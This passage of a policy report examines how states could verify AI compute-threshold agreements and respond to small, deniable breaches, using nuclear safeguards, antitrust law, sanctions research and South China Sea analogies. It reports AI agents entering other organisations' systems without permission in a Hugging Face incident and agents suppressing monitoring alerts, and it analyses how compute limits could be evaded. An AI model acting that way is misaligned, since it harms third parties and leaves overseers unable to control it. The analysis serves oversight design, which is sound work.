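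*Hardware attestation* means that equipment produces proof of what it ran. Some leading chips can already do this through "confidential computing", which keeps the data secret while showing which program processed it. Designing new functions into chips would take years, and a rival would be hard to convince that the circuits had no hidden purpose. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about separate devices, for example in network equipment. Engineers might finish these in several months of concentrated work, and could build them with older manufacturing methods that both sides can inspect.

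### How much of this would work today?

Harack and colleagues start from four pessimistic assumptions: developers can train a model across many small sites almost as efficiently as at one large site, algorithms may improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and an agreement may have to cover even that work.

Under these assumptions, they still find that states could verify many kinds of agreement without any speculative technology. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They can't yet verify rules about what happens inside data centers, which Daley's case requires, but could after about five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to verify even then, which fits the experience with drones whose autonomy depends on a software setting. They also find that states can make later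 agreements easier by starting now, for example by funding research on verification and tracking chips.

Scher and Thiergart also conclude that verification is probably feasible, even if states need it very soon. Most of the technical methods they review need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For instance, inspectors could check that only a low-bandwidth connection leads out of each group of 128 chips. Each group could still run a finished model to answer users' questions, but developers could not efficiently combine many groups for a large training run.

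The two reports agree more closely than independent studies might, because Aaron Scher co-wrote both. Both also assume governments badly want the agreement to work.

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a long halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the terms of such a halt:

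- No state may allow a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the assumptions in the table above, they would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an owner who kept to the limit could not easily break the ban alone.

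These limits are strict. The MIRI researchers estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what they would allow. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals that would ban training above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. Proposals can differ by a factor of a thousand because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, which is also why the MIRI researchers chose a low limit.

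### Three ways for a threshold to fail

The main difficulty with an **undeclared cluster** is finding it. A state that has one is plainly breaking the agreement, and inspectors who find the site will have strong evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first on undeclared clusters if the threshold falls, because smaller sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings.

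The secretariat may know about every chip and still miss a **run divided among sites or firms**, because it may not know which jobs belong together. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and three companies each carry out a job of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Nobody has to declare anything if they are training three separate models, but if the jobs all contribute to one model, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the state should have declared the run.

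Of the three, this is the most like the small, deniable breaches that developers are accused of. Each job is permitted by itself, so the state can admit to all of them and deny only that they form one run. It would help if the agreement counted all the computation that goes into a model, wherever it happens and whoever pays for it. SB 53 does some of this by counting later fine-tuning toward its threshold, and the MIRI proposal has a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, since large models need a lot of it.

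**Better algorithms** make the rule obsolete. If developers learn to get the same capability from less computation, a state can stay below the threshold and still build the systems the agreement was meant to give warning of, without hiding a site or falsifying records.

### How quickly would a threshold become obsolete?

Suppose that a certain capability takes *C* FLOP today and that the amount falls by a factor of *r* each year. It will reach the threshold *L* after

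*t* = log(*C*/*L*) / log(*r*) years.

If the threshold is 10^24 FLOP and the capability takes 10^25 when the states sign, then *C*/*L* is 10.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
| --- | --- |
| Twofold | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two to six, and Barnett cites estimates from three to 60. At the lowest rate, the agreement would still lose its purpose in less than a presidential term, even if both states complied perfectly.

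These rates are uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much capability rose each year among models trained with similar amounts of compute, and the results range from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If that pattern continues, a state that keeps its runs small would gain less from new algorithms than the usual figures imply, and the threshold would last longer.

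Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. At a threefold yearly rate, that is almost two years of progress at once, so an annual review of the threshold could come too late. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, and a limit on training does not cover this.

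States could keep the rule from becoming obsolete by repeatedly lowering the threshold, but detection would become much harder because the secretariat would have to watch smaller clusters too. If it initially needed to find every site with 10,000 chips, then at the threefold rate it would need to find those with 1,000 chips after 2.1 years and those with 100 after 4.2. Satellites are unlikely to find sites of either size.

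The MIRI proposal would instead restrict the research that produces better algorithms. Inspectors would interview researchers, and whistleblowers could report secret work. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. But a ban on research would be much more demanding than Daley's warning system, and it would work less well once AI systems can do the research themselves.

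It is hard to call the state's conduct defection, because the other state would see the same models whether or not the evasion was deliberate. The government is evading the norm if it directs companies toward efficiency to avoid declaring its training runs, but if they improve their algorithms for ordinary commercial reasons, the rule is just out of date. The talks on lowering the threshold might provide better evidence of intent, particularly if one state kept finding reasons to postpone them.

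### Could inspectors account for chips as they do for plutonium?

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with slow cheating for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes *abrupt diversion*, in which a state removes enough material for a bomb at once, from *protracted diversion*, in which it removes small amounts that add up to the same quantity.

The agency calls that amount a *significant quantity*. At roughly this level, nobody can rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg, so a plant that lost 0.7 kg a month would lose slightly more than a significant quantity in a year.

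To look for such losses, inspectors draw up a balance for each accounting period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The balance should be zero, but measurements are never exact. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its balance may be wrong by 1% of that, or 80 kg. This is ten significant quantities, so a thief could take enough plutonium for a bomb and the loss would still be smaller than the possible error. The IAEA lists this as a known way to conceal diversion. Inspectors therefore look for patterns across successive balances, with methods such as the cumulative-sum test, and use seals and cameras.

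Inspectors also have limited time to detect cheating. The IAEA estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into metal parts for a weapon, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detection should roughly match these periods, so inspectors need to more often check the materials that can be converted faster.

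Scher and Thiergart describe a similar method for chips, which they call *compute accounting*. Inspectors multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period, subtract the chip-hours used for verified work, and check whether the remainder would be enough for a forbidden run.

The share of chip-hours left unaccounted for would have to be very small. On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. A data center with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so the run would use 0.8% of them, and an error of 1% could hide it. For a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.08% of the chip-hours. Digital records can be more exact than scales, but inspectors would also need proof that chips listed as idle were really idle.

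The secretariat would depend on records made while the chips were running, because nobody can recount last month's chip-hours the way they could reweigh plutonium. A state can't store unused chip-hours, but it can save a half-trained model and continue training it later, so small diversions of computing time can accumulate much as diverted plutonium does.

The deadline would also be tighter. With all 100,000 chips, a state could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about three days, so monthly visits would be useless against an abrupt diversion. Inspectors can put recovered plutonium back under seal, but they may never be able to confirm that a state has deleted every copy of a model, as Barnett points out. Daley therefore wants monitoring to continue during training, because an alarm would come too late once the state had trained and copied the model.

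Chip inspectors would also lack a stable threshold like the "significant quantity" used in nuclear inspections. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little, while the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model is unknown and falling.

### Why can more monitoring mean less agreement?

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have explained why arms control is rare even when both sides would gain from it. Each state needs enough access to tell whether its rival is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a war. If checking compliance takes more access than the rival can safely give, they won't reach an agreement.

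How often this happens depends partly on the technology. Daley cites work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize from a distance. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who goes inside to check will also see commercial secrets.

A training cluster is too large to hide easily, but the same chips may serve both a chatbot and an intelligence agency. Inspectors checking whether a training run stayed below an agreed compute threshold might also learn how fast a country can bring its chips together, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work.

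Better tools for analyzing the data help the secretariat recognize a forbidden run, but they also let a rival infer more from harmless records, including records it collected years earlier. The inspected state may therefore release fewer records. Its rival is then less sure of compliance and asks for more access, which revives the inspected state's fear of spying.

Barnett warns that states may keep inspectors out of military data centers. As with secret weapon reviews, a refusal would not show whether the state had anything to hide.

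Daley's proposed remedy is *filterability*. Inspectors should learn whether the state is complying and as little else as possible, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected and kept. The hashes and the neutral data center are attempts at this. Daley considers it unproven that any such system would withstand a hostile state. Harack and colleagues add the simpler precaution of building AI data centers away from sensitive military sites so that inspectors have less to see.

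Even with a perfect filter, states would still have to agree on how much checking is enough. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. They asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three.

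Each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept and how much spying it would risk, not on the science. If 50 tremors a year remained unexplained and one of them was a bomb, inspectors who chose at random would find it 6% of the time with three visits and 14% of the time with seven. Real inspectors would have chosen better than that, but they could still have missed the bomb with either number of visits. The governments also disagreed about other things, including how inspections would work, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

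Nancy Gallagher, who has written a history of these disputes, argues that "adequate" verification is a political judgment. Technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers but doesn't determine which is right. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. Supporters could reply that digging such a cavity in secret would be difficult and that getting caught would have serious consequences.

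A compute threshold would lead to the same argument. Opponents of the agreement could quote Koopmanschap and Barten on the hidden clusters that nobody can rule out, and supporters could quote them on how hard it is to hide a large one. The two governments would have to decide how big a secret run they must be able to catch, how soon, and with what probability.

Daley suggests that American and Chinese experts start testing monitoring methods together before their governments commit to positions. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing much of the system for verifying the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a fixed compute threshold will be about ten times too high after two years.

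## What can be done about breaches too small to punish?

In January 1961, while diplomats were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, the strategist Fred Iklé argued in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*) that a government thinking of cheating considers the likely response as well as the risk of getting caught. There may be no response if the evidence is open to dispute, allies want to keep the agreement going, or voters don't want to pay for a new arms race.

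Almost any response to a small breach is a greater burden than the breach itself. A responder can still do something useful by starting with the least burdensome measures and saving the others until it has more evidence.

### Asking for an explanation

Suppose a developer promised "adequate time" for outside testing and gave testers four weeks with its latest model. Someone can ask what the developer meant by "adequate" and why it chose four weeks. A dated answer commits the developer to an interpretation and a reason, which critics can compare with what it says next year. The answer may also settle the matter if the rule was unclear or somebody made a mistake.

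From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could privately raise doubts about each other's compliance with arms control agreements through a permanent body, the Standing Consultative Commission. AI developers have no equivalent. A commission for them could take written questions, require answers within 30 days and publish the agreed interpretation of the disputed norm, so that the next developer couldn't claim the wording was unclear.

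Asking for an explanation works less well when the other side decides how fully to answer. After the attack on Hugging Face, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California also subpoenaed the company, the Los Angeles Times reports (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). The state says it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, so the two sides now disagree about whether it explained itself as well as about what it did.

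The main objection to talks is that they take time, which a developer in the middle of a campaign of breaches can use for the next one. A deadline reduces this problem. In private talks, both sides may also settle on a weaker interpretation of the norm to avoid a quarrel.

### Publicity

A critic can also publicize the breach, which takes few resources and may prompt customers, employees or legislators to act. OpenAI dropped its exit agreements after Vox reported on them, and published a disclosure framework 12 days after outside researchers described its agents' activity on the German wiki. But criticism did little to hurry xAI when it missed its own deadline for a safety framework. These are only a few cases, but publicity probably works best when the conduct is easy to understand and the company needs the goodwill of the people it has offended.

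Public criticism can also backfire by making a breach look normal. *Crafting Normative Messages to Protect the Environment* (2003), by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, describes an experiment in Arizona's Petrified Forest, where visitors steal pieces of fossil wood. Visitors stole nearly 8% of the marked pieces when a sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, and less than 2% when a sign simply asked them not to. AI companies may not behave like park visitors, but Granovetter's model also predicts that developers will copy a breach they believe is common. A critic who writes that "every lab breaks its promises" may therefore do harm, especially if four out of five labs kept the promise in question.

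### Penalties that start small

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she reports that the lasting ones usually had *graduated sanctions*. A first offender received a small penalty, which rose if the offense was serious or repeated. The small penalty reminded the offender that others were watching and reassured everyone else that they weren't the only ones obeying. It was also easy enough to impose that neighbors would do it. Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found good support overall for her design principles, which include graduated sanctions.

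The farmers Ostrom studied could see each other's fields, and they all suffered if the water ran out. Most people who would be harmed by an AI developer's shortcut can't see it or penalize the developer for it.

People may also treat a small penalty as a price for breaking the rule. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an example from day-care centers in Haifa in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Six centers introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. A developer might likewise be happy to pay to skip a test, so the penalty has to rise.

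A *cumulative trigger* makes several small breaches together bring a response that none would bring alone, much as penalty points can cost a driver a license. Here is a specimen clause:

1. An independent reviewer records a deviation when a developer does less than it promised. The reviewer measures this against the original commitment, not last year's practice, and first gives the developer 14 days to explain.
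2. A deviation counts as one point if the developer disclosed it within 30 days, and as two if it did not.
3. Deviations with the same cause count as one.
4. Points lapse after 24 months.
5. At three points, the developer must publish an explanation and a plan to fix the problem. At five, it must open two years of records to an outside auditor. At seven, it may not release a new frontier model until the auditor confirms that it has fixed the problem.

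Suppose a developer commits three small breaches (all invented):

| Date | Breach | Excuse | Points | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2027 | Gives testers four weeks instead of six, and says so in the system card | A tight schedule | 1 | 1 |
| October 2027 | Drops a promised test without mentioning it; a critic notices | The test was outdated | 2 | 3 |
| June 2028 | Shows the auditor one of two models; the auditor reports it | Security | 2 | 5 |

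The three breaches together justify opening two years of records, though no single one would have. The reviewer doesn't have to prove that the breaches were part of a plan.

The clause has weaknesses. A developer that discloses one deviation a year never has more than two live points, so it can break one promise a year forever. The developer in the table would also argue that all three deviations came from one understaffed team and should count once. If the reviewer agreed, the total would be two points and nothing would happen, so the third rule probably needs a narrow definition of "cause".

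Even honest developers will sometimes trigger the clause. Suppose a careful developer averages one disclosed deviation every two years and a careless one averages four, with each deviation independent of the others. The chance of three or more in a given two-year period is about 8% for the careful developer and 76% for the careless one, so three points should require only an explanation from the developer.

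### Making the breach harder to commit

Penalties depend on catching someone. If a shortcut saves a developer $5 million and outsiders catch one shortcut in ten, the fine has to exceed $50 million to make the shortcut unprofitable on average. A rule that removes the saving can be less severe. For example, a regulator could forbid the release of a model until the outside testers confirm in writing that they had their six weeks to test it.

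Strategists call this *deterrence by denial*, and Maass wants international law to use it in the gray zone. He objects that the law now relies on punishment after the event, through military self-defense or the prosecution of leaders who start wars, neither of which suits a small and deniable act. His alternative has three steps:

1. States agree on a legal definition of gray-zone aggression, which makes it easier to condemn together.
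2. They make the particular methods crimes, so that the people who carry them out run a personal risk. The state behind them must then spend more or give up.
3. They share intelligence and police work across borders, so that they can establish attribution faster.

Under this scheme, ordinary police and prosecutors can act against the saboteur or hacker, so the victim no longer has to choose between accepting the loss and escalating. The nearest equivalent for AI might be the proposed requirement that cloud companies identify their customers, which would make it harder for a state to conceal its role by acting through a private firm.

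Maass proposes a strategy but reports no results from it, and the record of existing criminal law is discouraging. The United States has charged many foreign government hackers who remain in their own countries, where it cannot arrest them. Denial also burdens everyone, because the six-week rule would delay an honest developer's model as long as a dishonest one's, and might delay a useful security fix along with it.

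### Taking a developer to court

The fines in AI laws vary widely in how much they can deter. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If regulators catch one breach in ten, a fine of that size makes a breach unprofitable only when the developer gains less than $100,000 from it. An EU fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, which at the same detection rate would offset a gain of up to €60 million. But a regulator is unlikely to impose the maximum fine for a late document.

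American states have so far relied more on older, broader laws against misleading consumers. Florida sued OpenAI in June under its law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, among others, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). On 14 October eight state attorneys general each filed a suit alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026).

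Those suits concern the product. California's, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, concerns how OpenAI develops and tests its models. It makes two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** California law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments, and that it let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission.
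- **Public nuisance.** This covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed warnings, and did not follow its own internal policies. The state wants a court to order better monitoring and secure testing environments (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*) and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

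OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company points to the technical and independent reports it published, its stronger safeguards and its new disclosure framework. No court has ruled on either claim, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, from the following Sunday, Bonta only repeats his accusations.

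The deception claim matters most for vague commitments. California needs to show that OpenAI described its test environment in a way that was likely to mislead people, and it doesn't need a rule on how strong that environment must be to do so. A reassuring sentence on a company's website could therefore have more legal force than the White House Accord.

The nuisance claim requires no promise, but courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against an opioid manufacturer because it thought the trial court had applied nuisance law too broadly.

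California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control once against both named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for the company. But a court could count more violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, because it accepted each deceptive communication as a separate violation. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could still matter more than the money.

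### How harsh responses discourage disclosure

Much of California's evidence comes from OpenAI, including the count of more than 80 losses of control. The state also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. In November a coalition of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to block their development of AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that these groups also use developers' words, citing executives' past warnings about catastrophe. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer to investigate and disclose less.

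Suppose a developer that cares only about the penalty finds an incident that outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering. It will disclose the incident only if the penalty for a hidden breach is more than five times the penalty for a disclosed one. Under the specimen clause, the penalty is only twice as large, so the developer has reason to disclose only when discovery is more likely than not. Assigning six points to every hidden deviation would fix this, but a single undisclosed deviation would then be enough to open the developer's records.

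Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. A pilot in the United States who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, if the violation did not involve a crime or an accident. The regulator gives up some penalties but learns about many more errors. An AI version would also need to exclude deliberate violations, or developers could break rules on purpose and avoid penalties by reporting the breaches in time.

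### Why can't companies enforce the norms themselves?

Other developers often know best when a shortcut is unreasonable, and they lose customers to a firm that takes one. They could agree to punish the firm, for example by refusing to sell it computing capacity, but that agreement might be illegal.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of some agreements, but condemn others automatically, including price fixing and deals between competitors to limit output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pact to slow AI development as a limit on output, in which case a good safety reason probably wouldn't save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from an engineers' society, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering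 endangers the public.

Joint punishment has been ruled illegal before. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers boycotted shops that sold copies of its members' designs. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, and held that the boycott would not have been justified even if the copying was against the law.

Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors for good reasons. Five established developers could use a safety pact to keep out a sixth with better or cheaper models, leaving customers with worse models or higher prices. Existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, give only partial protection. Holland & Knight suggests that companies are on safer ground if they invest jointly in safety research while each decides its own timetable. Developers can also host embedded evaluators without any agreement between competitors. For anything stronger, Amodei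 acknowledged in September that the companies would need government support, possibly including waivers of antitrust rules. A cumulative trigger would therefore be safer if a regulator controlled it rather than the signatories.

### Suspending one's own promise

A state that thinks another is cheating can stop meeting some of its own commitments. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it can suspend a treaty only over a "material breach", such as the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. That excludes most small breaches. For these, the general law of state responsibility allows countermeasures, which must be proportionate and meant to bring the other state back into compliance. If one government delayed a required warning about an AI incident, the other might withhold some technical details from its next warning but still send it. If a commitment is only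 political, a state can stop keeping it at any time.

When states retaliate this way, each copying what it thinks the other did last time, a single false alarm can start a cycle of retaliation. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod found that a player does better in such conditions if it sometimes forgives, for instance by leaving about one defection in ten unpunished. But a party using salami tactics would also benefit from this forgiveness.

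States could also build limits into AI chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025) imagine a tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip, and they compare two kinds of agreement. In a verification agreement, the processor only proves what the chip has computed, and other states respond if something is wrong. In a ruleset agreement, the chip does not run forbidden computations, and no state can change the rules alone.

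The second sounds safer, but Aarne and Petrie argue that the first may leave less to gain from defection. They set the value of the agreement at 1 for each of two states. If one defects, the agreement ends and a race begins. Defection doesn't pay as long as

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1,

where *W* is the value of winning the race, *d* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both, and *p* is the chance that the first defector would otherwise win. With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, *p* has to stay below 74%.

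In a verification agreement, a state that catches its rival defecting can start racing immediately, so the rival's chance of winning stays near 50%. Defection is then worth about 0.68, less than keeping the agreement. Under a ruleset, a state might secretly find a way to disable the rules on its own chips while its rival's chips still obeyed them. If that raised its chance of winning to 80%, defection would be worth 1.08.

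Aarne and Petrie note an exception for cases where a few hours of forbidden work could give one side a decisive lead. Rules inside the chip would then be better, because nobody could respond in time. A verification agreement could also collapse suddenly, since both sides would still have many unrestricted chips. The result also depends heavily on the numbers. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, *p* has to stay below 56%.

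This model fits small breaches badly because it assumes that any detected defection ends the agreement. On the same figures, the agreement is worth 1 to a state and an even race is worth about 0.68, so the state would rather tolerate any loss smaller than about 0.32 than leave. A rival could take 0.05 from it six times without making its threat to leave believable. Aarne and Petrie accept that real conduct ranges from refusing one inspection to using a secret data center, and that stability may depend on how well states handle the cases in between.

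Requiring chips to have a regularly renewed license to operate would partly address one deniable breach, in which a government claims that some chips were lost but actually moves them to a secret site. Other states could insist that nobody renew the licenses for the missing chips, and an honest government would lose nothing by agreeing.

Chip inspections are also likely to miss small breaches. If inspectors thoroughly test one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices, but less than a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100.

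### Threatening sabotage

The most dangerous response is to damage the other side's AI project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states may already deter each other this way. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its project, first covertly or by cyberattack, and in the extreme case by bombing data centers.

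Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that this would stay stable. It works only while rivals can see and damage each other's projects. They probably can while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but that could change. Security would also have to stop terrorists from stealing a model while remaining weak enough for a rival government to look in. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high. They work at MIRI and favor an international halt, so they are not neutral between the options, but this worry doesn't depend on their other views.

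A threat this severe also needs a line that both sides recognize, such as troops crossing a border or the first use of a nuclear weapon. AI progress mostly has no such line, because each model is only a little more capable than the last. A state would have to decide that one small improvement justified attacking a data center. Its rival could stop just short of that point, wait, and then point out how small the next step was. The states could instead agree on a limit on training compute, which is easier to define, but better algorithms would soon allow more capable models to be trained within it.

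A saboteur could act on a smaller scale, for example by corrupting a few training runs, but that would itself be a small, deniable breach. The target might also mistake the sabotage for a software bug and learn nothing about which breaches would be punished, or it might blame the wrong country.

### How sure must a responder be?

All these responses can fall on an innocent party. Suppose that one suspicious case in ten is a real breach, and that a detection method raises the alarm for 60% of real breaches and 5% of innocent cases. Out of 1,000 cases:

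| | Real breaches | Innocent cases | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One alarm | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Two independent alarms | 36 | About 2 | 94% |

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases are breaches, and that a detection method flags 60 of them along with 5% of the 900 innocent cases. It then flags 45 innocent parties, so the probability that a flagged party is guilty is only 57%. Responders who wait for a second, independent alarm will accuse almost no innocent parties, but they will miss 64 of the 100 breaches. If two watchdogs rely on the same leaked document, the second alarm adds no evidence and the probability stays at 57%.

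The more harm a mistaken response would do, the more certain the responder needs to be. If punishing an innocent party is *k* times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the responder should act only when the probability of a breach exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). An unnecessary question might be a quarter as bad as a missed breach, so 20% is enough. A public accusation requires 50% if a false one is as bad as a missed breach, and a suspension requires 75% if a wrongful one is three times as bad. One alarm would justify the question and, narrowly, the accusation, and two would justify the suspension. If wrongly sabotaging a rival is 50 times as bad as missing a breach, the responder needs 98%, and even two alarms would not be enough.

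Better detection doesn't always strengthen deterrence. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, studies a defender who faces several possible attackers and can't be sure which one attacked. In their model, reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can weaken it.

Suppose, for example, that an alarm follows six intrusions by state A and two by other states, so A causes 75% of these alarms. The defender retaliates against A if it is at least 70% sure that A is responsible, and A knows this. The defender then installs a more sensitive system, which raises the same alarm for two more intrusions by other states. A's share falls to 60%, so the defender no longer retaliates and A has less reason to hold back. The other states may also become bolder, because a more aggressive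 A attracts suspicion that would otherwise fall on them.

Baliga and colleagues also found that a defender deters attacks better if it can commit to its response in advance, but that it shouldn't always commit to retaliating more after every signal. This would be a reason for the specimen clause to fix the points and penalties beforehand, and to count only deviations that the reviewer can confidently attribute to the developer.

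## Where do comparisons with other gray-zone settings break down?

Governments dealt with small, deniable breaches long before AI, and most advice on detecting and responding to them comes from other fields. Some of that advice depends on conditions that don't hold for AI. The most useful comparisons are with maritime disputes, cyberattacks, nuclear and missile agreements, biological weapons and car emissions.

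### Island-building in the South China Sea

In 2002 China and its Southeast Asian neighbors promised self-restraint in the South China Sea, including not settling uninhabited reefs. In 2013 China began piling dredged sand onto seven reefs in the Spratly Islands, which other governments also claim. It already occupied all seven, so it could say it was not settling anywhere new. Rinehart (2015), in *Chinese Land Reclamation in the South China Sea*, puts the new land at more than 2,000 acres by June 2015.

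That month China announced that it would finish the reclamation within days. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), which tracks the work by satellite, judged that only two of the seven projects were complete the day after the announcement (AMTI's *Diplomacy Changes, Construction Continues* (2015)). In September Xi Jinping said at the White House that China did not intend to militarize the islands. Less than two years later, AMTI (2017) concluded that China could send combat aircraft and mobile missile launchers there at any time.

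China began building up land again in October 2025, at Antelope Reef in the Paracel Islands. AMTI's *Antelope Reef Could Now Be the Largest Island in the South China* measured about 1,490 acres of new land there. The Straits Times' *China bolsters South China Sea push with new island runway* reports that the island is getting a runway nearly 3 km long. China says the work is for civilians. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *China completes first stage of work at disputed South China Sea reef* (2026) expect the island to form part of China's largest military base. Vietnam called the construction illegal, but few others in the region have objected.

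China also uses a *maritime militia*, fishing boats that help the state press its claims. *Deterring Maritime Gray Zone Aggression Ethically with Emerging Technologies* (Ang, 2019) explains that a state can benefit from a militia's aggression while disclaiming responsibility for it. That has become harder because videos of the boats helping China's coast guard are now familiar to news audiences worldwide, as AMTI's *Behind the Curtain* notes. Exposure has not reduced the number of boats. Newswav's *China's maritime militia presence in South China Sea hit record high* gives a daily average of 241 at the monitored reefs in 2025, up from 232 the year before. China has also increased its official coast guard presence at Scarborough Shoal, which the Philippines claims. AMTI's *Eyes on the Prize* counted 516 ship-days there in 2024 and 1,099 in 2025.

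Other countries have copied China's island-building. When China had almost 3,000 acres of new land in the Spratlys, Vietnam had just over 120, according to AMTI's *Vietnam's Island Building*. Vietnam now has about 2,771 acres, compared with 5,460 for China across both island groups (AMTI's *Keeping Score*). Vietnam had its own reasons to build, including fear of China, but its construction makes it harder for anyone to say that building islands is unacceptable.

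AI developers could follow the same pattern of narrow promises, salami tactics and copying. But a weaker safety test may leave no trace outside the company, whereas anyone with a satellite image can measure an island. CEPA's commentary suggests answering small encroachments with small encroachments of one's own. That might work in territorial disputes, but a developer that shortens its safety tests because a competitor did only adds to the danger.

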